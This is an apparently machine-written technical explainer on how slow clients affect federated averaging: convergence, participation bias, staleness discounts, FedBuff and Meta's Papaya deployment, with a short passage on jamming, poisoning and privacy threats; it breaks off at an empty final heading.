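# Slow clients in federated averaging: effects on convergence, the global model and attacks

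## How federated averaging works and what slow clients change

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones, hospital computers or radio sensors. Each device, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result, its update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a shared version, the global model, and sends it out for more training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the field and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). Google has used it to train the next-word predictor in its phone keyboard. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes this application and the production system behind it.

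Clients are rarely equally fast. A new phone on good wi-fi may finish training in a fraction of the time an old phone on a poor connection needs, and the original algorithm has no way to use an update that arrives late. How the server treats slow clients affects the speed of training, whose data the finished model reflects, and what an attacker can do.

### One round

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random group of clients, $S_t$, and sends each of them the current global model, a long list of numbers (weights) written $w_t$. This sending is the broadcast, or downlink. Each client then runs stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch $b$ of its own examples, measures the model's error $\ell$ on them, and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the error:

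$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. The client repeats this for every batch, often passing over its whole dataset several times, and sends its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server over the uplink. The server takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j} \, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$. If two clients report, one with 300 examples and one with 100, the first client's model gets three quarters of the weight in the new global model.

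The average is simple to justify when every client participates and takes a single step on all its data at once, because the result is exactly the step that a single computer would take on the pooled data. When clients take many local steps, the two results are no longer equal, but the clients need to communicate far less often. McMahan and colleagues designed the algorithm for phones that spend more time communicating over slow connections than computing.

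The 2016 paper's formula sums over all clients in the system, even though only a sample trains in any round. In the pseudo-code for Google's system, Bonawitz and colleagues divide by the total weight of the clients that actually reported, as the formula above does. Their clients also send the change in the model weights instead of the weights themselves. Both methods give the same global model if every client started from the same $w_t$, but a late client started from an older version. Averaging in its weights pulls the global model back towards that version, while adding its change applies a correction computed from the older model to the current one.

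### Why it matters whose updates arrive

Behind the averaging stands a goal, which Li, Talwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning*, write as

$$\min_w F(w), \qquad F(w) = \sum_k p_k F_k(w)$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error on client $k$'s data and the weights $p_k$ add up to 1. The designer chooses the $p_k$, usually giving every client the same weight or weighting each by its amount of data.

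If clients received the training examples at random, their data would be IID (independent and identically distributed). Each $F_k$ would then equal $F$ on average, and one client's update would be about as useful as another's. A missing client would leave the server with less data but would not bias the model.

Real clients hold non-IID data, meaning that the distribution differs between clients, because each phone records its owner's habits. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) groups these differences by where they arise. Inputs with the same label can differ, as when people write the same word with a different slant. Some labels can be more common on some clients than on others. Kangaroos, for example, appear almost only in photographs from Australia and zoos. The same input can also receive different labels, as when two people disagree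 on whether a sentence's tone is friendly. Most experiments imitate only the uneven spread of labels, by splitting an existing dataset so that each client holds an uneven share of them.

With non-IID data, losing a client can mean losing information that no other client supplies. The missing clients are also not a random sample. Li and colleagues point to devices in remote areas, which drop out more often because their connections are poor. Google's system trains only on phones that have at least 2 GB of memory, and only while they are charging and on an unmetered network. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that in some countries most people rarely have such a network. The global model shifts towards the data of clients that contribute more often, an effect called participation bias.

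### What the server can do about a late client

A straggler is a client that takes much longer than most to return its update. In *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026) list limited computing capacity and slow network connections as the usual causes.

The original algorithm is synchronous, meaning that the server waits for all the clients it selected. If client $k$ needs time $T_k$ to download, train and upload, the round lasts

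$$T_{\text{round}} = \max_{k \in S_t} T_k$$

If nine clients need one minute and a tenth needs ten, the round takes ten minutes, and the nine faster clients are idle for most of it. Larger groups are more likely to include a slow client. If one client in twenty is slow, a random group of 100 will include at least one in more than 99% of rounds. The benefit of waiting is that the server gets an update from every client it selected, and all of those updates start from the current global model. Huba, Nguyen and colleagues noted in *Papaya* (2021) that most systems in the literature worked this way.

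A server can instead drop updates that arrive late. Google's system sets a reporting window and ignores phones that miss it. To get $K$ updates, it invites $1.3K$ clients and closes the round when $K$ have reported. If too few report in time, it abandons the round. Dropping late updates shortens rounds, but *Pisces* (2022) objects that it wastes the slow clients' computation. Some designs avoid this waste by not inviting slow clients. For example, FedCS takes each device's computing and communication resources into account when selecting clients, according to *Federated Learning for Computationally-Constrained Heterogeneous Devices* (2023). Under both approaches, the slow clients' data contribute little or nothing to the model.

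An asynchronous server does not form groups. It changes the global model as soon as any update arrives, which is the rule in FedAsync, the algorithm of *Asynchronous Federated Optimization* (2019). A typical step, in the notation of *FedASMU* (2023), is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\, w_t + \alpha\, w_o^i$$

where $w_o^i$ is the model from client $i$, which started its training from version $o$ of the global model. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new global model is nine parts old model and one part client. FedAsync attaches a time stamp to every model it sends out, so the server knows how old a client's starting point was and can lower $\alpha$ for a late one. In the version that Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, set out, the server then returns the new global model to the client that has just reported, and to no one else. Nobody waits, but a single client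 moves the model each time.

Semi-asynchronous methods fall between synchronous and asynchronous ones. In one variant, the server stores updates as they arrive and changes the global model only when it has a set number of them, as in the FedBuff algorithm of *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021). This resembles Google's rule of closing a round after $K$ reports, except that an update that misses one batch goes into the next instead of being discarded. In another variant, the server updates the model at fixed intervals, combining whatever has arrived.

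### A timeline with one fast and one slow client

The effect of a slow client is easiest to see in the clock-driven variant, where the server changes the global model once per round using the updates that have arrived. Shi and Sagduyu (2022), in *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, write $s_i$ for client $i$'s update interval, the number of rounds it needs to produce one update. In this example, the fast client has $s = 1$ and the slow client has $s = 2$. Each client loads a new global model only after sending its update.

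| Round | Fast client's update | Slow client's update | Global model broadcast at the end | Does the slow client receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | $w_0$ | Yes |
| 1 | Trained on $w_0$, staleness 0 | None, still training on $w_0$ | $w_1$ | No |
| 2 | Trained on $w_1$, staleness 0 | Trained on $w_0$, staleness 1 | $w_2$ | Yes |
| 3 | Trained on $w_2$, staleness 0 | None, still training on $w_2$ | $w_3$ | No |
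| 4 | Trained on $w_3$, staleness 0 | Trained on $w_2$, staleness 1 | $w_4$ | Yes |

The slow client sends half as many updates as the fast one and never trains on $w_1$ or $w_3$. On a radio network, the broadcast of $w_1$ may well reach it, but it is still training on $w_0$ and does not use the newer version. In general, client $i$ has a participation rate of $1/s_i$, so it contributes to one round in every $s_i$ and trains on one broadcast model in every $s_i$.

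Staleness is the age, in rounds, of the global model on which a client computed its update. When the slow client reports in round 2, the current version is $w_1$ and the client trained on $w_0$, so the staleness is $1 - 0 = 1$. *FedStaleWeight* (2024) counts this way, so a fresh update has a staleness of 0. *FedASMU* adds 1, which gives a fresh update a staleness of 1 and the slow client's update a staleness of 2. Staleness values from different papers can therefore differ by one for the same delay.

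The unit of staleness can also vary. Li and colleagues relate staleness to the number of other devices that have sent updates since the client downloaded its copy. This count equals the number of new model versions if the server changes the model after every update, but not if it collects updates in a buffer first. If twelve other updates arrive while a client is training and the buffer holds four, the global model changes only three times.

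The other policies give different results for the same two clients. If the server waits for both, every round takes twice as long, the slow client receives each broadcast, and all updates have staleness 0. If the server closes each round at the fast client's pace and discards late work, the slow client contributes nothing. Now suppose the server applies each update as it arrives, and the fast client's second update arrives just before the slow client's first. The fast client has by then moved the model from $w_0$ to $w_2$, so the slow client's update has staleness 2. That update turns $w_2$ into $w_3$ after the fast client has begun training on $w_2$, so even the fast client's next update will have staleness 1.

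### Who might interfere

An attacker may be outside the system. Shi and Sagduyu study a jammer, who transmits radio noise to block messages. Jamming the uplink keeps a client's update from the server, which then averages the rest. If the downlink is jammed, a client does not receive the global model and continues training from its own previous model. The jammer can choose which messages to block but cannot change their contents. Because jamming uses energy and risks detection, the jammer has an attack budget, defined as the average number of transmissions it can block per round.

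A malicious client takes part in training like any other client but may send anything it likes. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine. It usually aims to poison the global model, which means damaging it through false data or false updates. In data poisoning, the adversary alters the client's training examples and then trains as normal. In update poisoning, the adversary alters the update, which allows far more precise control. The attack may make the model worse at everything or only on certain inputs. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that an adversary trains to label green cars as birds while it handles other pictures correctly. Malicious clients may also work together. Cox and colleagues assume that these clients also know when every other client will report and can send an update just before or just after.

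The usual defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule that a few extreme values cannot move far. If five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 for one model weight, the mean is 20.8 and the median is 1.0. The median protects the model only while most clients are honest, and it can discard an honest client's update because that client's data are unusual. It also needs several updates to compare. Cox and colleagues observe that a server which acts on each update as it arrives has little information for deciding whether to accept it.

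The server itself may threaten the clients' privacy rather than the model. *No Vandalism* (2024) defines a curious server as one that follows the protocol faithfully but tries to work out individual clients' updates or data. Updates can reveal a lot. McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model in which each weight belongs to one word, so the weights that change show exactly which words the user typed. In a large system, the aggregators, which are intermediate machines that add up updates for the server, may be curious too. Clients can protect themselves with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol in which they mask their updates so that the server learns only the sum.

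Researchers have mostly studied privacy and poisoning separately, and *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that their assumptions conflict. Privacy research assumes that the clients and server follow the protocol but may try to learn private information from what they see, while poisoning research assumes an honest server and malicious clients. Secure aggregation protects privacy by showing the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compare individual updates to find the false ones. It also works most naturally with a fixed group of clients that report together, which is one reason Bonawitz and colleagues give for keeping Google's system synchronous.

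## How unequal speeds pull the model towards fast clients

Fast clients send more updates than slow ones, which causes participation bias even if the server accepts every update. Asynchronous training amplifies this bias, according to *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). *A General Theory for Federated Optimization with Asynchronous and Heterogeneous Clients Updates* (Fraboni, Vidal and colleagues, 2022) derives how far the model shifts and which weights cancel the shift.

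### The loss that training minimises

In their analysis, the server adds up the changes that clients send:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \omega_i(t)\, \Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change that client $i$ made to whichever version of the global model it started from. The factor $\omega_i(t)$ equals $d_i$, the weight the server has chosen for client $i$, if the client's update arrives in round $t$. Otherwise it is 0. The average value of this factor is the client's expected aggregation weight:

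$$q_i = \Pr(\text{client } i \text{ contributes in a round}) \times d_i$$

For a client that reports every $s_i$ rounds, $q_i = d_i / s_i$.

Over many rounds, each client pulls the model towards its own data with strength $q_i$. Training therefore minimises

$$\bar F(w) = \sum_i q_i F_i(w)$$

and not the intended loss $F(w) = \sum_i p_i F_i(w)$. Multiplying every $q_i$ by the same number changes only the size of the steps, so the two losses have the same minimum whenever the $q_i$ are proportional to the $p_i$. With IID data the weights do not matter.

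The shift towards fast clients appears even with two clients and a model with a single weight, $x$. Suppose the fast client's loss is $x^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$, and the slow client's loss is $(x-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 1$. If both clients matter equally, training should minimize the average of the two losses, which is lowest at $x = 1/2$.

Now suppose that the slow client contributes every other round and the server sets $d_i = 1/2$ for both. The expected weights are $1/2$ for the fast client and $1/4$ for the slow one. At the minimum of the weighted loss the slope is zero:

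$$\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{4}(x-1) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With a learning rate of 0.2 and one local step per update, the model ends up alternating between 0.31, after a round with the fast client alone, and 0.34, after a round with both. Smaller steps bring both values closer to 1/3, but longer training does not move them towards 1/2.

Doubling the slow client's weight to $d = 1$ makes the expected weights equal and restores the answer of 1/2. At the same learning rate, the model alternates between 0.46 and 0.51. The swing is wider than before because the slow client's updates have twice the effect when they arrive.

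For a slow client with interval $s$ and no correction, the same calculation gives

$$x = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

At $s = 5$ the model settles around 1/6, and at $s = 10$ around 1/11, close to what the fast client would have learned alone. The general correction, $d_i = s_i p_i$, weights each client in proportion to its update interval.

### How close training gets to the minimum

Fraboni and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error after $N$ rounds in which each update contains $K$ local steps. They assume that:

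- every client's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, and its gradients have a bounded size;
- the gradient on a random batch is correct on average;
- every update arrives within a limited number of rounds;
- the learning rate is small enough, given the number of local steps and the longest delay;
- training divides into windows of $W$ rounds, and in each window every client gets its usual average weight $q_i$;
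- the weights of any two clients in the same round satisfy $\mathbb{E}[\omega_i \omega_j] = \alpha q_i q_j$, with one value of $\alpha$ for all pairs.

Then the loss, averaged over the course of training, exceeds the lowest possible value of $\bar F$ by at most

$$\epsilon_F + \epsilon_K + \epsilon_\alpha + \epsilon_\beta + \epsilon_W$$

| Term | What it measures | What makes it small |
|---|---|---|
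| $\epsilon_F$ | Distance from the initial model to the minimum of $\bar F$ | More steps in total |
| $\epsilon_K$ | Drift of each client towards its own data during local training | Fewer local steps; it is zero for $K = 1$ |
| $\epsilon_\alpha$ | Noise and delay in the combined update of the clients that report together | Short delays, small steps |
| $\epsilon_\beta$ | Extra disturbance when one client's weight in a round is far above its average | Similar participation in every round |
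| $\epsilon_W$ | Imbalance within a window, before slow clients have had their turn | Short windows; it is zero for $W = 1$ |

Both $\epsilon_\alpha$ and $\epsilon_\beta$ depend on the square of the delay times the square of $K$, so late updates with many local steps make them especially large. All five terms shrink towards zero in long training if the learning rate decreases suitably and the delays and the window stay short compared with the whole run.

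This guarantee concerns $\bar F$. For the intended loss $F$, the bound (now on the squared gradient) has a further term proportional to

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(p_i - \tilde q_i)^2}{\tilde q_i}$$

where $\tilde q_i$ is client $i$'s share of the total expected weight. This term measures participation bias, and neither more rounds nor smaller steps reduce it. In the two-client example $\chi^2 = (s-1)^2/4s$, which is 0.125 for $s=2$, 0.8 for $s=5$ and about 2 for $s=10$. The theorem multiplies $\chi^2$ by a measure of how much the clients disagree, so a large imbalance is harmless if one model suits everybody.

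Neural networks do not have convex losses, but Mahran, Maranjyan and Richtárik (2026), in *Rescaled Asynchronous SGD*, prove the corresponding result without assuming convexity, for clients that send one gradient at a time. If client $i$ needs time $T_i$ per gradient and the server uses the same step size for every client, training optimizes a loss that weights each client by $1/T_i$. The server can restore the intended loss by making the step size for client $i$ proportional to $T_i$.

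The correction slows training because it shrinks the steps of the clients that report most often. With equal steps, the dominant part of the training time grows with the harmonic mean of the clients' times, which depends mostly on the fast clients, while with corrected steps it grows with the ordinary mean. For clients that need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, these means are 2.6 and 6.2 seconds. The corrected method is still much faster than a server that waits for every client, because that server is limited by the slowest client's 16 seconds.

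### Waiting, not waiting and keeping a fixed clock

Synchronous averaging has no participation bias if all clients report in every round and do the same number of local steps. Fraboni and colleagues propose FedFix as a compromise between synchronous and asynchronous averaging. FedFix is the clock-driven rule from the timeline in the previous section, with rounds of length $\Delta t$ and weights that correct for each client's speed.

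| | Synchronous | Asynchronous | FedFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model changes | When all clients have reported | After every update | Every $\Delta t$ |
| Weight $d_i$ that removes the bias | $p_i$ | $p_i\, T_i \sum_j 1/T_j$ | $p_i \lceil T_i/\Delta t \rceil$ |
| Changes per unit of time | $1/T_{\max}$ | $\sum_j 1/T_j$ | $1/\Delta t$ |
| Longest delay, in rounds | 0 | Grows with the number of clients | About $T_{\max}/\Delta t$ |

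The brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean rounding up, so $\lceil T_i/\Delta t \rceil$ is the client's update interval $s_i$.

If three clients need 2, 3 and 5 minutes per update, a synchronous server changes the model 12 times an hour and an asynchronous one changes it 62 times. The asynchronous pattern of arrivals repeats only after 30 minutes and 31 updates, which is the window $W$ in the theorem. With more clients and times that line up less often, the window can become very large. FedFix with a two-minute clock changes the model 30 times an hour. Its clients have intervals of 1, 2 and 3 rounds, so the pattern repeats after six rounds, or 12 minutes. To fit this schedule, the three-minute client idles for one minute in every four.

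Per round, synchronous averaging has the best bound, followed by FedFix and then asynchronous averaging. But the asynchronous server completes the most rounds in a given time, at least $M$ times as many as the synchronous server if there are $M$ clients. Which method finishes first depends on how large the steps can be before conflicting updates destabilise the model.

Fraboni and colleagues tested the theory on simulated clients with four tasks. Two were recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the digits spread randomly over the clients in one and unevenly in the other. The third was classifying small photographs from CIFAR-10, and the fourth was predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works. In the setting with unequal hardware, the fastest clients reported up to five times as often as the slowest.

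They first compared equal weights with time-based weights under asynchronous averaging, using ten clients and one local step per update. Equal weights made faster progress at first but gave a worse final loss on all four tasks. The gap was twice as large for the unevenly spread digits as for the randomly spread ones. Time-based weights also generally made the loss more similar across clients. On three tasks, equal weights did better on the loss weighted by how often each client reports, as the theory predicts. The exception was Shakespeare, which they attribute to overfitting by a deeper model.

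Time-based weights made training less stable than equal weights did. On CIFAR-10, Fraboni and colleagues varied the number of local steps from 1 to 25, with a learning rate that suited equal weights. Beyond 8 steps, the loss fluctuated more with time-based weights, and beyond 15 it was also higher on average. Time-based weights give a slow client's update a weight above 1, so each of its updates changes the model more. The researchers expect them to outperform equal weights at any number of steps once the learning rate is tuned for time-based weights.

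The comparison of the three methods used CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare, with up to 50 clients and 10 local steps, and each method ran with its best local learning rate. When all clients were equally fast, synchronous averaging always beat asynchronous averaging. It sometimes did so with unequal hardware too, as on Shakespeare. FedFix, with $\Delta t$ at half a time unit, beat synchronous averaging in every scenario.

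Part of that advantage does not come from slow clients, because FedFix also converged faster than synchronous averaging when all clients were equally fast. Every client then needs two ticks of the clock and gets a doubled weight, which has the same effect as doubling the server's learning rate. Fraboni and colleagues attribute the faster convergence to this. Synchronous averaging kept a server learning rate of 1, so a fairer test would have tuned its rate as well.

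### Unequal work inside a synchronous round

A server that waits for every client can still arrive at 1/3 in the two-client example. It happens if the fast client takes two local steps per round and the slow client takes one. For small steps, twice as many steps move a client's model about twice as far, and the average of the two models then leans towards the fast client. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, show that if client $i$ takes $K_i$ steps, federated averaging minimises a loss in which its weight is

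$$\frac{p_i K_i}{\sum_j p_j K_j}$$

Unequal speeds make clients take different numbers of local steps when rounds have a fixed length and each client does as much as it can. In the original algorithm, even equally fast clients can take different numbers of steps, because each passes over its whole dataset the same number of times. A client with 300 examples takes three times as many steps as one with 100. The server also gives the larger client's model three times the weight, because it weights models by number of examples. The larger client therefore has 90% of the influence instead of the intended 75%.

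Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting error has a floor of $\chi^2\kappa^2$. Here $\chi^2$ compares the intended with the actual weights, as in the analysis of Fraboni and colleagues, and $\kappa^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ. Their remedy, FedNova, divides each client's change by its number of steps before averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \Big(\sum_j p_j K_j\Big) \sum_i p_i \frac{\Delta_i}{K_i}$$

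The first factor brings the update back to its usual size. In the example where the fast client takes two steps and the slow client takes one, FedNova shrinks the fast client's change by a quarter and enlarges the slow client's by half, and the model settles at 1/2. The server needs only the number of steps each client took, which may change from round to round.

FedProx, an older method from Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, limits the imbalance without removing it. It accepts whatever part of the work a slow client has finished when the round ends. It also adds a penalty to the loss that each client minimises during local training:

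$$F_i(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

The penalty grows with the distance from the global model $w_t$, so each additional step moves the client less. According to the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the penalty makes a client's influence proportional to $1-(1-\eta\mu)^{K_i}$ instead of $K_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For clients that take 408 and 16 steps, the ratio of their influence is 25.5 without the penalty, 6.6 if $\eta\mu = 0.01$ and 1.2 if $\eta\mu = 0.1$. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the bias, but it also slows training. At $\eta\mu = 0.1$, the 408 steps achieve only about as much as 10 steps without the penalty.

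Li and colleagues tested FedProx against a version of federated averaging that discards unfinished work. They selected ten clients per round, asked each for 20 passes over its data, and made 0%, 50% or 90% of the clients stop early. Accepting partial work made training faster and more stable, and adding the penalty improved training further. In highly heterogeneous settings, FedProx raised test accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. When the data were IID, discarding the stragglers' work did little damage.

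Wang and colleagues got a different result when they compared FedProx with averaging that keeps every client. They split CIFAR-10 unevenly over 16 clients and trained for 100 rounds. In the runs with two passes over the data, clients took between 16 and 408 local steps.

| Local training method | Passes over the data per round | Accuracy with the usual weights | Accuracy with FedNova's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
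| Plain gradient descent | 2 | 60.7% | 66.3% |
| With FedProx's penalty | 2 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Plain gradient descent | 2 to 5, at random | 64.2% | 73.2% |
| With FedProx's penalty | 2 to 5, at random | 63.7% | 73.4% |
| With SCAFFOLD's correction | 2 to 5, at random | 74.7% | 74.7% |

The penalty alone gave no improvement here, which suggests that much of FedProx's advantage in the earlier experiments came from keeping the stragglers' work. FedNova's weights added 5 to 10 percentage points, except when combined with SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects each client's steps using information about the others' and doubles the communication. FedProx also still requires the server to wait for clients before aggregating. *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) lists this synchronous aggregation as a weakness, along with the difficulty of choosing $\mu$.

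### What reweighting cannot repair

The correct weights depend on how often each client will report, which the server does not know at the start. *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging* (Wang and Ji, 2023) studies synchronous rounds in which each client takes part with some unknown probability. In its method, FedAU, each client weights its change by a running average of the gaps between its appearances, so a client that has appeared in every fifth round multiplies its change by 5 before sending it.

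Early estimates are unreliable, because one unusually long gap can give a client a huge weight. FedAU therefore cuts gaps off, typically at 50 rounds. A low cut-off makes the weights steadier but too small for clients that really do appear less often. In simulations with 250 clients, FedAU with a cut-off of 50 reached 77.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.1% for plain averaging. Cut-offs of 500 or more did much worse when some clients appeared very rarely.

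Using the clients' true participation probabilities gave 77.0% accuracy, slightly less than estimating them. Wang and Ji attribute this to chance variation. A client with a 2% chance of participating per round will appear 200 times in 10,000 rounds on average, but the actual number can easily be 172 or 228. The weight that balances its contribution is then about 58 or 44 instead of 50, and FedAU's estimate follows the actual count.

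Speeds that change are harder to handle. Fraboni and colleagues derive their weights for fixed update times, but the same formulas hold for times that vary randomly around a stable average. Mahran and colleagues also assume fixed times, and require that for any two clients one time is a whole multiple of the other. They tested their method on ten clients that each held a single digit from MNIST, with times that fluctuated randomly around constant averages, and performance was virtually the same as with fixed times. They leave lasting changes to future work. If a phone moves to a poor network for the rest of training, for example, its old weight is too small until the server or the client detects the change.

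Giving slow clients' updates more weight makes training noisier, even when the correct weights are known exactly. Suppose each update contains random error with variance $\sigma^2$ because it is computed on a random batch of data. Over $s$ rounds, a fast client sends $s$ updates with independent errors, whose variances add up to $s\sigma^2$. A slow client sends one update, which the server multiplies by $s$, so its error has variance $s^2\sigma^2$. The slow client therefore adds $s$ times as much variance for the same average contribution. A smaller learning rate reduces the noise but slows training for all clients.

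Changing $d_i$ cannot help a client that never reports, because its expected aggregation weight is zero whatever $d_i$ is. The model permanently loses what that client's data would contribute only if no other client holds similar data. Fraboni and colleagues show that it is enough for each type of data to have the right total weight, so a fast client can stand in for a slow one with the same type of data. The server usually cannot tell which clients are interchangeable, since it does not see their data.

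Clients that report only once are nearly as difficult, because one report isn't enough to estimate how often a client would return. Wang and Ji cite a proof that in this case no algorithm can minimize the intended loss without further information. They suggest grouping devices of the same model and region and estimating one participation rate per group.

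## Buffering late updates: FedBuff and tests of what is learned from stragglers

A server that accepts late updates has to decide how much each one should change a global model that has since been updated. The correction for participation bias gives slow clients' updates more weight because they arrive less often, whereas the two standard asynchronous algorithms, FedAsync and FedBuff, give them less because they are out of date.

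### FedAsync: a discount for age

Under FedAsync, an arriving model has weight $\alpha$ in the new global model. *Asynchronous Federated Optimization* lets this weight fall with the staleness $\tau$ of the arriving model:

$$\alpha_\tau = \alpha \cdot s(\tau)$$

The simplest choice is $s(\tau) = 1$, which ignores age. The polynomial rule is $s(\tau) = (\tau+1)^{-a}$. The hinge rule treats every update up to staleness $b$ as fresh and then cuts the weight sharply, to $1/(a(\tau-b)+1)$. With settings from the paper's image experiments ($a = 0.5$ for the polynomial rule, $a = 10$ and $b = 4$ for the hinge), the discounts are:

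| Staleness | 0 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Each client also adds a penalty like FedProx's to its local loss.

The paper's experiments used 100 simulated devices and two tasks, one with CIFAR-10 photographs and one with Wikipedia text. When staleness was at most 4, FedAsync needed fewer gradient steps than federated averaging to reach the same accuracy. This advantage shrank when staleness could reach 16, and in the worst case it disappeared. Training could become unstable with a large constant $\alpha$, and discounting old updates always gave better results.

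However, the simulation drew the staleness of each update at random, so no device was always late. If the same clients are late every time, the discount adds to participation bias. In the clock-driven setting, a client with update interval $s$ has staleness $s-1$, and the polynomial rule multiplies its weight by $1/\sqrt{s}$. The client already reports in only one round out of $s$, so its influence relative to a client that reports every round falls from $1/s$ to $1/s^{1.5}$. For $s = 4$, its relative influence is an eighth instead of a quarter.

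### FedBuff: one step for every K updates

FedBuff separates two numbers that a synchronous server ties together: how many clients train at the same time (the concurrency) and how many updates go into each change of the global model. Once the buffer holds $K$ changes $\Delta_i$, the server takes one step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta_g}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{1+\tau_i}}$$

Here $\eta_g$ is the server's learning rate, and the square root is FedAsync's polynomial discount with $a = 0.5$.

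A larger buffer size $K$ reduces noise by averaging out differences between clients. It also makes updates less stale, because the model changes less often while a client is training. If 1,000 clients train at once, about 1,000 other updates arrive during an average client's training, so the staleness of its update is about $1000/K$, or 100 for $K = 10$ and 10 for $K = 100$. However, with a larger $K$ the server takes fewer steps for the same amount of client work.

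*Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* measures this trade-off in client trips, where one trip is a download, one pass over the client's data and an upload. The tasks were classifying photographs of celebrities (CelebA, with one client per celebrity), judging the mood of tweets (Sent140, with one client per account) and CIFAR-10. With 1,000 clients training at once, the methods needed the following numbers of trips, in thousands, to reach a target accuracy:

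| Task and target | FedBuff, K = 1 | FedBuff, K = 10 | FedBuff, K = 100 | FedAsync | Synchronous, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 90% | 32.4 | 31.9 | 71.6 | 37.1 | 104 |
| Sent140, 69% | 190.0 | 124.7 | 178.2 | 308.9 | 216 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 76.7 | 67.5 | 102.5 | 73.3 | 122.7 |

A buffer of ten worked best on all three tasks, although on CelebA its lead over $K = 1$ was well within the variation between runs. The synchronous method was the strongest of its kind in the comparison and used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

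FedBuff leads the synchronous method in this table because it takes a step after every 10 updates instead of every 1,000. Stragglers don't contribute to this lead, since the table counts trips and not waiting time. Averaging over more clients makes each step more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Raising the number of clients per round from 100 to 1,000 cut the number of rounds by less than half.

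Another experiment isolated the effect of stragglers by setting $K$ to 1,000, so that both methods combined the same number of updates per step. FedBuff needed more trips on CelebA than the synchronous method (124,000 against 104,000) because some of its updates were stale. But it finished in 124 units of time, where one unit is a client's average training time, while a server that waited for every client took 446. A server that invited 1,300 clients and discarded the updates of the slowest 300 took 155.

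### Meta's deployment on phones

Meta ran FedBuff in Papaya, which Huba and colleagues described in 2021 as the first production system to support asynchronous federated training at scale. They trained a next-word prediction model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. The phones' training times varied by a factor of more than 100. With 1,000 phones per round, a synchronous round took 21 times as long as the average phone needed to train.

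Papaya's server has selectors that communicate with the phones, a coordinator that assigns each phone to a training task, and aggregators that add up the updates. As soon as a phone finishes or fails, the coordinator replaces it, so the number of phones training stays close to the maximum. The aggregator weights each update by the client's number of examples and the staleness discount, and it aborts clients whose staleness exceeds a set limit. Huba and colleagues found that a $K$ of 10–30% of the concurrency worked well.

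Papaya reached a target loss up to five times as fast as synchronous training with over-selection (Google's practice of inviting 30% more clients than needed), and with about an eighth of the communication. At low concurrency, when fewer phones trained at once, it was only twice as fast and used half the communication. Doubling the number of phones in the synchronous system from 1,300 to 2,600 cut its training time by only 17% and increased its communication by 73%.

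The deployment also measured how over-selection affects users with slow phones, which often had the most training examples. The figures below are perplexities after a million client updates. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is undecided between, so lower is better.

| Method | All clients | Clients at the 99th percentile of data volume | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, waiting for everyone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 131 |
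| Synchronous, with over-selection | 73.0 | 73.2 | 19 |
| FedBuff | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18 |

Discarding the slowest phones' work raised perplexity by 7% overall but by 53% for the clients with the most data. FedBuff and the server that waits for everyone are both unbiased, and FedBuff did better because it took more steps with the same million updates. In a separate comparison, FedBuff was 4.3 times as fast as over-selection. Huba and colleagues attribute about half of this speed-up to more frequent steps and the rest to avoiding over-selection's bias.

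Fast clients dominate in the previous section's calculation because each client starts again as soon as it has reported. Papaya, an asynchronous system, avoids this participation bias by filling the free place with a different phone, drawn from a huge population. A slow phone occupies its place for longer, but once it has started it delivers one update like any other. The clients that took part under FedBuff had almost the same distribution as those in the unbiased synchronous runs. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 0.0009, compared with 0.066 for over-selection.

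This comparison counts participants but does not account for how much weight each one received. With 1,300 phones training at once and $K = 100$, the average staleness is about 13. A phone that takes three times as long as average has a staleness of about 39, so the discount gives its update about 60% of the weight of an average one. The system also limited training to four minutes per phone, so the results do not cover clients that are hours late.

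### Language models on unequal machines

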